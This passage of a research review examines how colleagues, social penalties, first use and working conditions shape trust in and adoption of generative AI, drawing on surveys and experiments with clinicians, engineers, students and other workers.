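Later research covers more professions. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people, including an accountant, a lecturer and marketing staff, held between December 2024 and January 2025. They too learned from colleagues' examples. A software engineer had not thought of using Copilot to write tests for his code until he learned at a weekly meeting that it could. A marketing worker said a group finds a tool's weaknesses faster than one person "going around in circles". However, some thought people could learn to use AI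 well only through practice, which would limit what a non-user can learn from colleagues' descriptions.

Freelancers in *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) valued advice from peers because they could trace who gave it, the conditions under which it had worked and the results. They were talking about learning in general rather than choosing AI tools, but the developers looked for similar information. Freelancers without strong networks had less access to such advice.

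### What people post about AI

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in about 230,000 posts written between November 2022 and June 2025 in 39 Reddit communities, most of them about AI or related technology. Groups of five people judged whether each post in a sample of 2,690 expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three of the five agreed, used them to compare language models, and had the best-performing model label the rest of the collection. Models also assigned each post one main reason and one type of author.

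Trust appeared in 31% of posts and distrust in 26%, while 41% expressed neither. Only 1% expressed both, but this is probably an undercount, because the model detected just 15% of the mixed posts in the test sample.

Trust was more common than distrust among business leaders, academics, software developers and other technology professionals. Distrust was more common among AI ethicists and the general public. Educators and other knowledge workers were about evenly split. The paper is inconsistent about journalists, since its results show them leaning toward distrust but its discussion describes them as leaning toward trust. A Drexel University news article about the research, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, matches the results. The groups are approximate because the model inferred from each post what kind of person wrote it.

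Personal experience was by far the most common reason for both trust and distrust. Posts rarely cited the experiences of friends, family or colleagues, and Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that such outside influences are only supplementary.

That conclusion may not hold for non-users. Each post received only one reason, so if someone tried ChatGPT because a colleague praised it and then wrote about the results, the post would count as personal experience. People who have never used AI also have less to write about in a community devoted to it. And a post about personal experience becomes testimony for its readers. One post in the sample complained that GPT-4 was suddenly working badly and asked, "Anyone else noticing this?" A non-user who read the replies would form an opinion entirely from other people's experience.

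The people who post are also not representative of users. Reddit's users are younger and more interested in technology than the general population, and people may be more likely to write about an unusual result than an ordinary one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users get ordinary results from a chatbot, 50 get excellent ones and 50 get terrible ones. If 1% of the first group, 20% of the second and 40% of the third write about it, readers will see 9 ordinary reports, 10 excellent ones and 20 terrible ones. Even if every post were honest, about half would describe a terrible result, although only 5% of users had one.

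### How colleagues judge people who use AI

*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians think less of a doctor who uses AI. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the doctor used no AI, used generative AI to check a decision, or used it as the main way of reaching one.

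| Average rating | No AI | AI to check a decision | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience the doctor provides (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians can expect AI to help and still think less of a colleague who uses it. They rated a colleague's clinical skill about 1.5 standard deviations lower when the colleague used AI as the main tool, a very large effect, and about 0.6 lower when the colleague used it only as a check. The same clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their own institution as more useful (4.96).

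Some of this penalty may not be prejudice. A doctor who lets a chatbot choose a drug may be less able to choose one herself. But that explains less well why the doctor who used AI only as a check also received lower ratings. The clinicians who took part may also be unusual, since they responded to an invitation sent to a mailing list of about 4,000.

Outside medicine, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less willing to tell colleagues which tool they had used.

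In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

The third experiment tested whether such opinions affect hiring. In it, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had done on a task. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users.

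In the fourth study, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI themselves were more likely to think that candidates who did were lazy, and so rated them as less suited to the job, especially when the task was manual. For the digital task, participants rated candidates who used AI slightly higher than those who did not.

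The participants judged strangers from a few facts. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between colleagues who know each other, for instance if someone with a long record of hard work starts using AI.

Some people will even pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in the UK could spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of others who had counted small pictures in a grid. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had relied entirely on AI, and they destroyed more the more someone had used it. Some people destroy others' money in such games without any grievance, so AI use may not explain the whole 36%. Effort was also almost the only thing to reward in this task, so it is a poor model of a pharmacist's job.

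Disapproval may also affect how colleagues treat each other. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people tend to see colleagues who work with AI as dependent on it and to help them less.

These experiments measure how people judge AI users, not whether seeing those judgements makes non-users trust AI less. A pharmacist might avoid chatbots to protect her reputation even if she thinks well of them. Only 14% of the non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of others' judgement as even a minor reason, but the survey covered the general public rather than professionals whose careers depend on colleagues' opinions.

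### How a profession can misread its own opinion

If AI users keep quiet and critics speak openly, a profession can seem more hostile to AI than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 pharmacists approve of using chatbots for patient leaflets and 40 disapprove. If half of the critics say so at work but only one in ten supporters does, a new pharmacist will hear 20 objections and 6 favourable opinions. She might conclude that 77% of her colleagues disapprove. If three of the six outspoken supporters then decide they are outnumbered and stop talking, 87% of the opinions the next new pharmacist hears will be objections, although nobody has changed their mind. Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance.

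Xia's interviews suggest that silence about AI at work may be enough to make people expect disapproval. One worker thought that everyone used AI "but no one is saying it to each other", because the employer's policy was still a draft. Another hid her use from older colleagues who she thought would tell her to look things up in books. A marketing worker worried that colleagues might consider AI inaccurate or unethical, although she had never heard anyone say so.

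Hiding AI use can also earn someone respect. One worker used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and did not tell her he had used it. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he believed the secret put him ahead. Another interviewee, who writes bids for contracts, teased colleagues about text they had obviously taken from ChatGPT, partly to show that she could spot it. A non-user in the same office would hear about the bad text but not that AI had fixed the spreadsheet.

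Some people keep quiet about AI because they find it unremarkable, not because they are afraid. A professor told Xia's team that she didn't discuss generative AI over coffee, just as she wouldn't discuss Excel. Survey results also differ on how common it is to hide AI use. In an industry survey reported by ITPro, a technology news site, two in three people had noticed colleagues using AI without admitting it. But in a 2026 survey described in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, nearly 80% of American knowledge workers said they were open about their use with managers and peers.

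Both figures could be right. If one worker in five hides AI use, about two thirds of people with five close colleagues will have at least one colleague who does. The 80% might also be too high, since people who hide their AI use at work may not admit it in a survey.

There appears to be no direct evidence that members of a profession have misjudged their colleagues' opinions of AI. To test this directly, researchers would ask members of one profession what they think of colleagues who use AI and what they believe most of their colleagues think, then compare the answers. The closest research gives the idea mixed support.

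*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI because they expected human resources managers to give them lower scores for using it. When the workers scored other people, they also gave lower scores to those who relied more on AI. Reif and colleagues likewise found that people who use AI both expect and receive harsher judgments, so the penalty is real, though workers may overestimate it.

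Evidence is mixed on whether people hide their AI use enough to make it look rarer than it is. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees' AI use* reports that senior executives guessed that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did. That gap is consistent with widespread hiding. But in a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, described by the education news site The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI and 90% thought the average student did. If hiding had made AI use look rare, the students should have underestimated it.

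The students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated other people's, or both. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that asking about other people is a classic indirect questioning technique. Students also see chatbots open on laptops around campus, which could make use look more common than it is. A pharmacist working alone at a counter has fewer chances to see other people using AI.

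A hospital could run the missing test cheaply by asking its pharmacists anonymously whether they approve of using a chatbot for leaflets and how many colleagues they think would agree, then telling a random half of them the true figure. If that half later became more willing than the rest to try or discuss chatbots, mistaken beliefs about colleagues had been holding them back.

### How approval differs between workplaces and changes over time

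People in the same profession can be encouraged or discouraged from using AI by those around them. In *The Influencing Factors of Medical Postgraduates’ Usage Intention*, some young researchers described laboratories that paid for AI tools and whose members recommended them to one another, while others used such tools less because their supervisors had reservations. *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students’ experiences with generative AI-assisted learning* describes a student who worried about falling behind because the excellent students around her used chatbots, and others who used AI in secret because they feared penalties.

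Approval also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised others far less for using AI to write code or organise a schedule than for using it on social tasks, where using it can seem uncaring. Colleagues might therefore accept a pharmacist using a chatbot to plan the staff rota but not to write to a bereaved family.

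Software development offers some evidence that the penalty can fade. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers reviewed identical code. They rated the programmer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the programmer had used AI, and the penalty was greater for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) studied developers of whom 97.8% used AI to write code, and found no such penalty when programmers disclosed AI use in the note attached to a code change.

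That paper points out that only 41% of the reviewers in Gai's earlier research had adopted AI, and that those adopters marked AI users down by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. If only non-adopters penalise AI users, the average penalty would be 59% of the non-adopters' penalty in a group with 41% adopters, and 2% of it in a group with 98% adopters.

This calculation assumes that late adopters of AI will become as lenient as early adopters, who may have been more tolerant to begin with (another selection effect). Schilke and Reimann expected the penalty to persist as adoption grew, and Atlassian's results give their view some support. In its survey, 94% of American knowledge workers had used AI in the previous month. Yet in its separate experiment with 961 such workers, those who learned that a colleague had used AI for an email were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that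 colleague for a prominent project than those who saw the same email without knowing about the AI.

The tendency to see AI users as lazy almost disappeared among workers who said their company celebrated AI use. Atlassian concludes that companies should change their culture and have leaders use AI visibly. But it did not assign workers to different cultures, and people who already approve of AI may be more likely to join such companies or to describe their own that way. Atlassian also sells workplace software with AI features, so it stands to gain if companies follow its advice.

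The clinicians may also rate less harshly now than in 2024, given how quickly generative AI spread among the UK GPs described earlier. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard, using it reveals less about a person, and that colleagues also respond to the results of AI-assisted work.

In some workplaces the pressure has already reversed. Molly Sands, who heads the Atlassian team behind the research, says that people in the technology industry who don't use AI now have to explain themselves. A non-user under that pressure might start using AI, or praise it in front of colleagues, without thinking any better of it.

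## What first use changes and what it leaves alone

People who try an AI tool for the first time tend to like it more and find it more useful afterward, but their trust in its output changes much less. This was true of engineers in a 2023 trial and computer science students in 2025. Most of them started out undecided, however, so these results are weak evidence of how first use would affect someone who firmly distrusts the tool, such as a pharmacist given a chatbot by a hospital.

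### Engineers and GitHub Copilot

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) describe a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They ran it in the summer of 2023 at a large software company where Copilot had been available for about a year but was not yet in wide use. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers, and 228 joined. About half of them had never used an AI coding tool, a third had used one a few times, and 16% were fairly regular users.

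Before the trial began, the engineers said how far they agreed with statements about AI coding tools.

| Opinion of AI coding tools | Agreed, with Copilot experience | Agreed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| They are useful in my job | 86% | 44% |
| I like using them | 72% | 43% |
| They are reliable | About 30% | About 30% |
| I trust the code they produce | About 20% | About 20% |

Most engineers in both groups gave neutral answers about trust. In NORC's poll of the general public, by contrast, daily users trusted AI's information far more than people who had never used it. Engineers at one company have similar training and must answer for the code they submit, which may explain why their views on trust differed less. But only about 36 of them had used Copilot, so a gap of ten percentage points between the groups could have gone unnoticed.

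Butler and colleagues interpret the gap in usefulness as a sign that people "find value only once they try it", but the answers at this stage could not establish that. The researchers counted engineers who had installed Copilot and "played around a little" as inexperienced, so the group included anyone who had tried it briefly, found it useless and stopped. About two in five of the inexperienced engineers had used AI coding tools a few times. The 44% therefore combines guesses about an unfamiliar tool with the opinions of people who had already tried one.

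Engineers who had heard of Copilot but were not using it much explained why in their own words. The most common reasons were:

- being too busy (17% of responses);
- not expecting it to work well (12%);
- technical problems, such as errors during installation (10%);
- not feeling a need for it (10%);
- not knowing it was available (8%);
- having no instructions for getting access (8%).

Practical obstacles made up 43% of responses, about twice the 22% that expressed a low opinion of Copilot or its usefulness. Another 6% of the developers did not want to pay for it, although their company provided it free.

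### Three weeks with Copilot

The researchers then randomly divided the inexperienced engineers into a group that received Copilot and a control group that agreed to avoid generative AI. They balanced the groups by gender and by how much participants already liked and trusted AI coding tools. The experienced engineers carried on as before. Everyone received a short diary to fill in each day and answered the original questions again after three weeks.

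In the Copilot group, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Agreement that they generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, a rise of borderline statistical significance. Trust did not change significantly.

The diaries help explain how people could like a tool without trusting it more. Engineers used Copilot to write comments, documentation and repetitive code, and many asked it questions instead of using a search engine. One was "SHOCKED at how well it wrote docs". Another called its suggestions "deceivingly smart" because they came very close but missed something basic. A third wrote, "Now I don't know if I can trust it", annoyed that Copilot had copied an identifier from elsewhere in a file instead of creating a new one.

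Engineers can read and test a suggestion before using it, so a wrong one may waste only a few minutes of their time. A pharmacist could correct a leaflet drafted by a chatbot and still save time. But if checking a chatbot's dose took her as long as looking it up herself, a chatbot she did not trust would save her no time. Usefulness may therefore depend more on trust in work where checking is slow.

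Only 106 people finished the trial and followed their instructions. Of these, 35 were in the Copilot group, 29 were in the control group, and the rest already had experience. With 35 people, the rise of 0.29 in perceived correctness narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If answers about trust varied as much, trust could have risen by a quarter of a point without the test detecting it.

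Butler and colleagues also compared each group's answers before and after the trial, but didn't test whether attitudes changed more in one group than in the other. For example, agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 in the Copilot group. That might look like an effect of Copilot, but agreement rose almost as much in the control group, from 4.23 to 4.46. Copilot probably did make people like AI tools more, because a rise as large as the Copilot group's 0.89 points would probably have been significant in the control group too, and the paper reports no significant rise there. The size of the effect is less certain, because the control group's liking could have risen by a smaller amount. If it rose by 0.3 points, Copilot would account for only 0.59 of the 0.89.

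About a quarter of the people given Copilot never used it, and about a quarter of the control group tried generative AI anyway. Leaving these people out of the comparison, as the researchers did, could have brought back a selection effect if the engineers who never opened Copilot were the most doubtful. The final groups differed in other ways too. For example, ten of the 35 Copilot users were women, compared with three of the 29 controls.

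Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so they had an interest in a favourable result. They still published several unfavourable ones. Trust did not change significantly, and records of the engineers' work showed no significant effect on how much code they changed, how many changes they submitted or how long they spent programming.

In the trial, low opinions of Copilot's usefulness improved with use, which supports part of the view that distrust comes from inexperience. The trial does not test whether use reduces distrust, because most engineers were neutral about trust at the start and there was little distrust to reduce.

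### Effects on wider views of AI

A good experience with one tool may not change what someone thinks about AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and the others did not.

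The conversation made people fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more, but also view its abilities more critically. It also reduced fear of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. People's hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, found a broader effect three months later. In July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

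People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think that AI products do more good than harm. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity and to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more or less worried about losing their own jobs to technology, but they were more supportive of government retraining programmes, perhaps because they expected AI to help them and harm other people.

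The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The differences of 5 to 10 percentage points that Haslberger and colleagues found are roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If the 220 people in the first experiment were split evenly, it could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a wider effect as small as theirs. Also, people who had just used ChatGPT on realistic office tasks had better evidence of its usefulness than people who had only chatted with it.

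Neither experiment was a pure test of first use. Everyone in the larger one already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it at least once a week. Haslberger and colleagues think complete beginners might have reacted more strongly. But people who had opened an account were at least curious about ChatGPT, so the sample left out anyone who refused to sign up.

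The kind of first experience may also matter. *Use Matters* describes a laboratory experiment in which people had three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it increased their acceptance of AI, especially when they explored it with guidance rather than using it for a practical purpose. Guided exploration also encouraged the belief that technology can solve all the world's major problems. An hour of exploring a chatbot might therefore make a hospital's pharmacists more enthusiastic without teaching them whether it can check a dose.

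### A Danish panel from before ChatGPT

Researchers in central Denmark asked the same 5,899 people in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed its risks. This let them track attitudes over years, which hour-long experiments can't do. By the second survey, 20% had used ChatGPT, but only 13% of those users did so often.

People who later tried ChatGPT were already more favourable to AI in 2022, which is direct evidence of a selection effect. At that time, 62% of them thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who did not go on to try it.

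Using ChatGPT was linked to a change in attitude mainly among people who had been unsure. Of the 226 unsure people who went on to try it, 29% had decided by 2024 that the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of the 2,010 who had not tried it. Those who had tried it had about three times the odds of making this change rather than staying unsure, after adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting to match the wider population.

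In an unweighted analysis, unsure people who had tried ChatGPT were also more likely than those who hadn't to decide that the risks were greater. Using it may therefore have helped people make up their minds without always making them more favourable.

People who already had an opinion in 2022 were less likely to become unsure if they used ChatGPT, but there was no clear sign that using it made their views more positive or negative. Only 196 people had thought in 2022 that the risks were greater, and about 32 of them went on to use ChatGPT, which is too few to show much about whether using it changes sceptics' minds.

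Over the same two years, the share of all participants who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The shift was smaller among people who had used ChatGPT. But those people had chosen to try it, and the researchers did not measure what else they had read or used, so the panel data do not show that using ChatGPT caused the difference. The participants were also older than the general population, and about half had diabetes. Someone who likes using ChatGPT for recipes might still object to software that reads scans.

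### Trust after longer use

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students in a course that began in April 2025. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, which by then included a chat window and could use a whole codebase as context for its answers.

The students first attended an 80-minute class. The instructor explained how language models generate text and demonstrated Copilot's features, pointing out some of its mistakes. The students then used Copilot for a small task, and afterward spent about ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After each stage, they reported whether their trust had changed.

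| Reported change in trust | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| No change | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

The small task had probably given students too favourable an impression of Copilot. In the longer project, it sometimes could not find the right part of the program or fix its own errors. Among the students whose trust fell, 54% mentioned wrong code, and the same share mentioned needing a competent programmer to finish work Copilot could not do. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the class, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 reported a fall.

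The students also rated their trust directly at each stage, and those ratings hardly changed. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 before the class to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" went from 3.18 to 3.06 and then 3.31. None of these changes was statistically significant. Students may have noticed changes too small for the scale to capture, or they may have reported a change partly because they were asked about one directly.

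Other ratings rose significantly. After the class, students' agreement that they understood how Copilot behaves rose from 2.59 to 3.58, and their preference for using it rose from 2.38 to 2.89. After the project, they also agreed more that its output was as good as a highly competent person's. As in the trial with engineers, using the tool made people more willing to choose it but did not clearly make them trust it more.

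This study had no control group, so news or other coursework could have caused some of the changes. Students may also have taken the instructor's choice to teach Copilot as an endorsement. Students with no experience of Copilot were more likely than the others to report increased trust after the class (60% compared with 39%), as the inexperience view would predict, but this difference could be due to chance. After the project, the difference had almost disappeared (40% compared with 39%).

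Surveys of working developers also suggest that long-term use does not steadily build trust. In 2023, 44% of respondents to the annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used AI tools (Stack Overflow, *Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). In 2025, 84% used them or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI's output fell from 43% to 33% (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*), while the share who did not trust it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

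New users with less trust could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. If the 76% had kept their opinions and none of the extra 8% had trusted AI, trust among everyone using or planning to use it would have fallen only from 43% to about 39%. Developers may also have begun giving AI harder work, as the students did. The Decoder describes developers' frustration with code that is "almost right, but not quite".

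These surveys do not follow the same people, however. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) reports that respondents choose to take part and may not represent all developers. The number of respondents also fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in the latest survey, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Some of the fall in trust could therefore come from a change in who answered.

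### How expectations affect the experience

Using a tool gives people evidence about it, but their expectations can affect both the evidence they get and how they interpret it. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot that offered mental health support. They told some participants that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and others that it had no motives. People who believed it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

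The effect was stronger when the chatbot ran on GPT-3 than when it used a much simpler program. The researchers also found signs of a feedback loop in which people and the chatbot reinforced the original belief as they talked. A pharmacist who expects useless answers might similarly type a few vague words, receive a vague reply and take it as proof she was right.

People can also keep high expectations of AI after being warned about it. Agnes Kloft and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell letters apart on a screen. They told participants that an AI would adapt the display and that this would either improve or worsen their performance, but there was no AI. Participants expected to do well with the supposed AI whichever description they had read, and they tended to do slightly better when they thought it was running. A doctor's own doubts about AI might affect her more, though, because years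 of professional experience influence people much more than a sentence from a researcher.

In the programming trial described earlier, developers worked more slowly with AI but thought it had made them faster, which shows how long a mistaken expectation can last. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from a project they knew well and predict how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025.

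| | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the tasks | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' first prediction was 43 percentage points away from the measured result, and their final estimate was still 39 points away. Using AI on real work corrected less than a tenth of their error. Outside experts did no better. Those in economics predicted savings of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

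The developers did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long the same task took with and without AI. A pharmacist who drafts a leaflet with a chatbot likewise doesn't find out how long it would have taken without one.

Of the developers, 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT before, though only 44% had used Cursor, so the study did not test first use. Its estimate was also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% more time. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI may help more when someone is new to a program.

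### What later results suggest about speed

When METR repeated the trial with tools from late 2025, it found signs of faster work, but the uncertainty was large. The plausible range for the change in time taken ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original developers who returned, and from 15% less to 9% more for new participants.

By then, many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task while the developer does something else. This made it hard for some of them to record how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

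*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed the same data and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. People may therefore have some idea of where AI will help them even if they misjudge how much.

In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Someone might, for instance, use AI to build an attractive chart very quickly when the project hardly needed one.

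Some of these answers may have been too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. One possible reason is that they knew from the earlier trial how badly developers had judged their own speed. If so, published evidence helped them interpret their own experience of using AI. Their jobs may also have offered fewer chances to benefit from AI, so the survey does not establish why they reported smaller gains.

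### Older tools and today's non-users

Much of the evidence on first use comes from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then.

| Study | Date | Tool | Earlier experience with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | April 2023 | Chatbot running on GPT-3.5 | Many people had little or no experience of chatbots |
| Butler and colleagues | Summer 2023 | GitHub Copilot | None or very little in the group that received it |
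| Haslberger and colleagues | July 2023 | ChatGPT | Everyone had an account, but 23% never used it |
| Danish panel | 2022 and 2024 | ChatGPT | None at the first survey |
| Shah and colleagues | Spring 2025 | GitHub Copilot | About half had never used it |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 44% had used Cursor |

In 2023, one engineer in the Copilot trial wrote that the tool mostly completed single lines. Someone who tried an agent today could watch it finish a whole task, which might impress her much more. First use might therefore raise liking and perceived usefulness more than it did in the trial.

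The effect of better tools on trust is harder to predict. They make fewer obvious mistakes, which should make people more willing to rely on them. But an engineer can check one suggested line in seconds, while checking an agent's changes to dozens of files might take her an hour. Unless she trusts the agent enough to skip some of that checking, it may save her little time. Trust could then matter more to an agent's usefulness than it did to Copilot's in 2023.

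The group of non-users has changed as well. In the summer of 2023, an engineer who had never tried Copilot might just have been busy. People who still avoid AI at the end of 2026 have had three more years to try it, so a larger share of them may have firm objections. A repeat of the Copilot trial with today's tools would need to include enough of these people to study them separately.

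## Whether attitudes or working conditions decide who adopts AI

People who trust AI are more likely to use it, but a favourable opinion is not enough. A hospital can block a chatbot that its pharmacists like, or require them to use one they distrust. In a large Danish experiment, workers who learned how much time ChatGPT might save them changed their estimates of the savings but used it no more than other workers. However, where employers already provide AI, many of the remaining non-users object to it or see no use for it, so attitudes may matter more once the practical obstacles are gone.

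### Evidence that attitudes predict adoption

In *What Guides Our Choices?*, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2024) surveyed 238 software developers at GitHub and Microsoft. Developers whose trust in generative AI was one standard deviation higher had an intention to use it that was about 0.49 standard deviations stronger, after adjustment for factors such as attitude to risk and confidence with computers. Intention predicted reported use with a coefficient of 0.57. Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.28, so a large difference in trust went with a modest difference in reported use through intention.

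The strongest predictor of trust was the quality of the tools' output (0.60). Developers can judge that quality best after using the tools, so much of the trust in this survey was probably learned trust. Trust also depended on the task. One developer used AI for side projects and small scripts but not for code "that I can put my name behind in production".

For *Navigating workplace AI adoption*, Nguyen, Watson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,047 working adults through a research website and another 177 through social media advertisements. They asked how much people trusted AI at work, how much they liked the idea of using it, and whether they intended to. People who scored one point higher on trust, on a five-point scale, scored 0.56 points higher on liking in the larger sample and 0.62 points higher in the smaller one. Each extra point of liking was associated with 0.30 and 0.35 points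 more intention, respectively. After accounting for liking, trust had no significant link with intention, which suggests that trust matters mainly by making AI more appealing.

However, the questions about liking and intention may have measured almost the same thing. In the smaller sample, the answers overlapped slightly more than the researchers' limit for treating the two as separate. The survey also did not measure use, so it cannot show how many people acted on their intentions.

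Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can show whether trust or use came first. An employer could also have influenced both trust and use. For example, if a hospital trains some of its pharmacists to use a chatbot, the training could make them more likely both to use it and to trust it.

| | Trained (50) | Untrained (50) | Everyone (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 10 | 50 |
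| Users who trust the chatbot | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Non-users | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Non-users who trust the chatbot | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Across the hospital, 68% of users trust the chatbot, compared with 32% of non-users. But among trained pharmacists, 80% of both users and non-users trust it, and among untrained pharmacists, 20% of both groups do. Trust makes no difference to use in this example, but a survey that ignored training would make it look important.

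For the panel study *Examining the Diffusion of Innovations from a Dynamic, Differential-Effects Perspective*, Xu, Kee and colleagues (2024) surveyed employees three times. Employees who saw AI as a threat to their job security became more negative about adopting it. Employees were more positive if they thought AI had advantages over existing methods, suited their work or produced results they could see.

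In one study, being able to try AI improved attitudes only among employees who already viewed it favourably, while visible results had more influence on those who viewed it negatively. A hospital might therefore persuade sceptical pharmacists more effectively by showing them a colleague's results than by offering them a trial. But the study tracked attitudes toward adoption, not adoption itself, so it does not show that employees who became more negative used AI less.

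One study, *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024), did track use, surveying 222 students in the Netherlands twice, eight months apart. On seven-point scales, their average use of ChatGPT for their studies fell from 3.67 to 3.05, and their trust in it fell from 3.84 to 3.08. Students whose trust fell more also tended to reduce their use more (a standardised coefficient of 0.39). Together with age and gender, changes in trust, unease about ChatGPT and sense of control over using it explained about a quarter of the variation in how students' use changed.

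It remains unclear which change led to the other, because both happened over the same eight months. A student might have stopped using ChatGPT after losing trust in it, or lost interest after her university restricted it and then rated it less highly. The students had all used ChatGPT before the first survey, so the results concern continued use rather than adoption by non-users. Students who used ChatGPT more at the first date also tended to use it less than others at the second, with a correlation of −0.25. Answers from the same people at two dates usually agree to some extent, and the paper does not explain why these did not.

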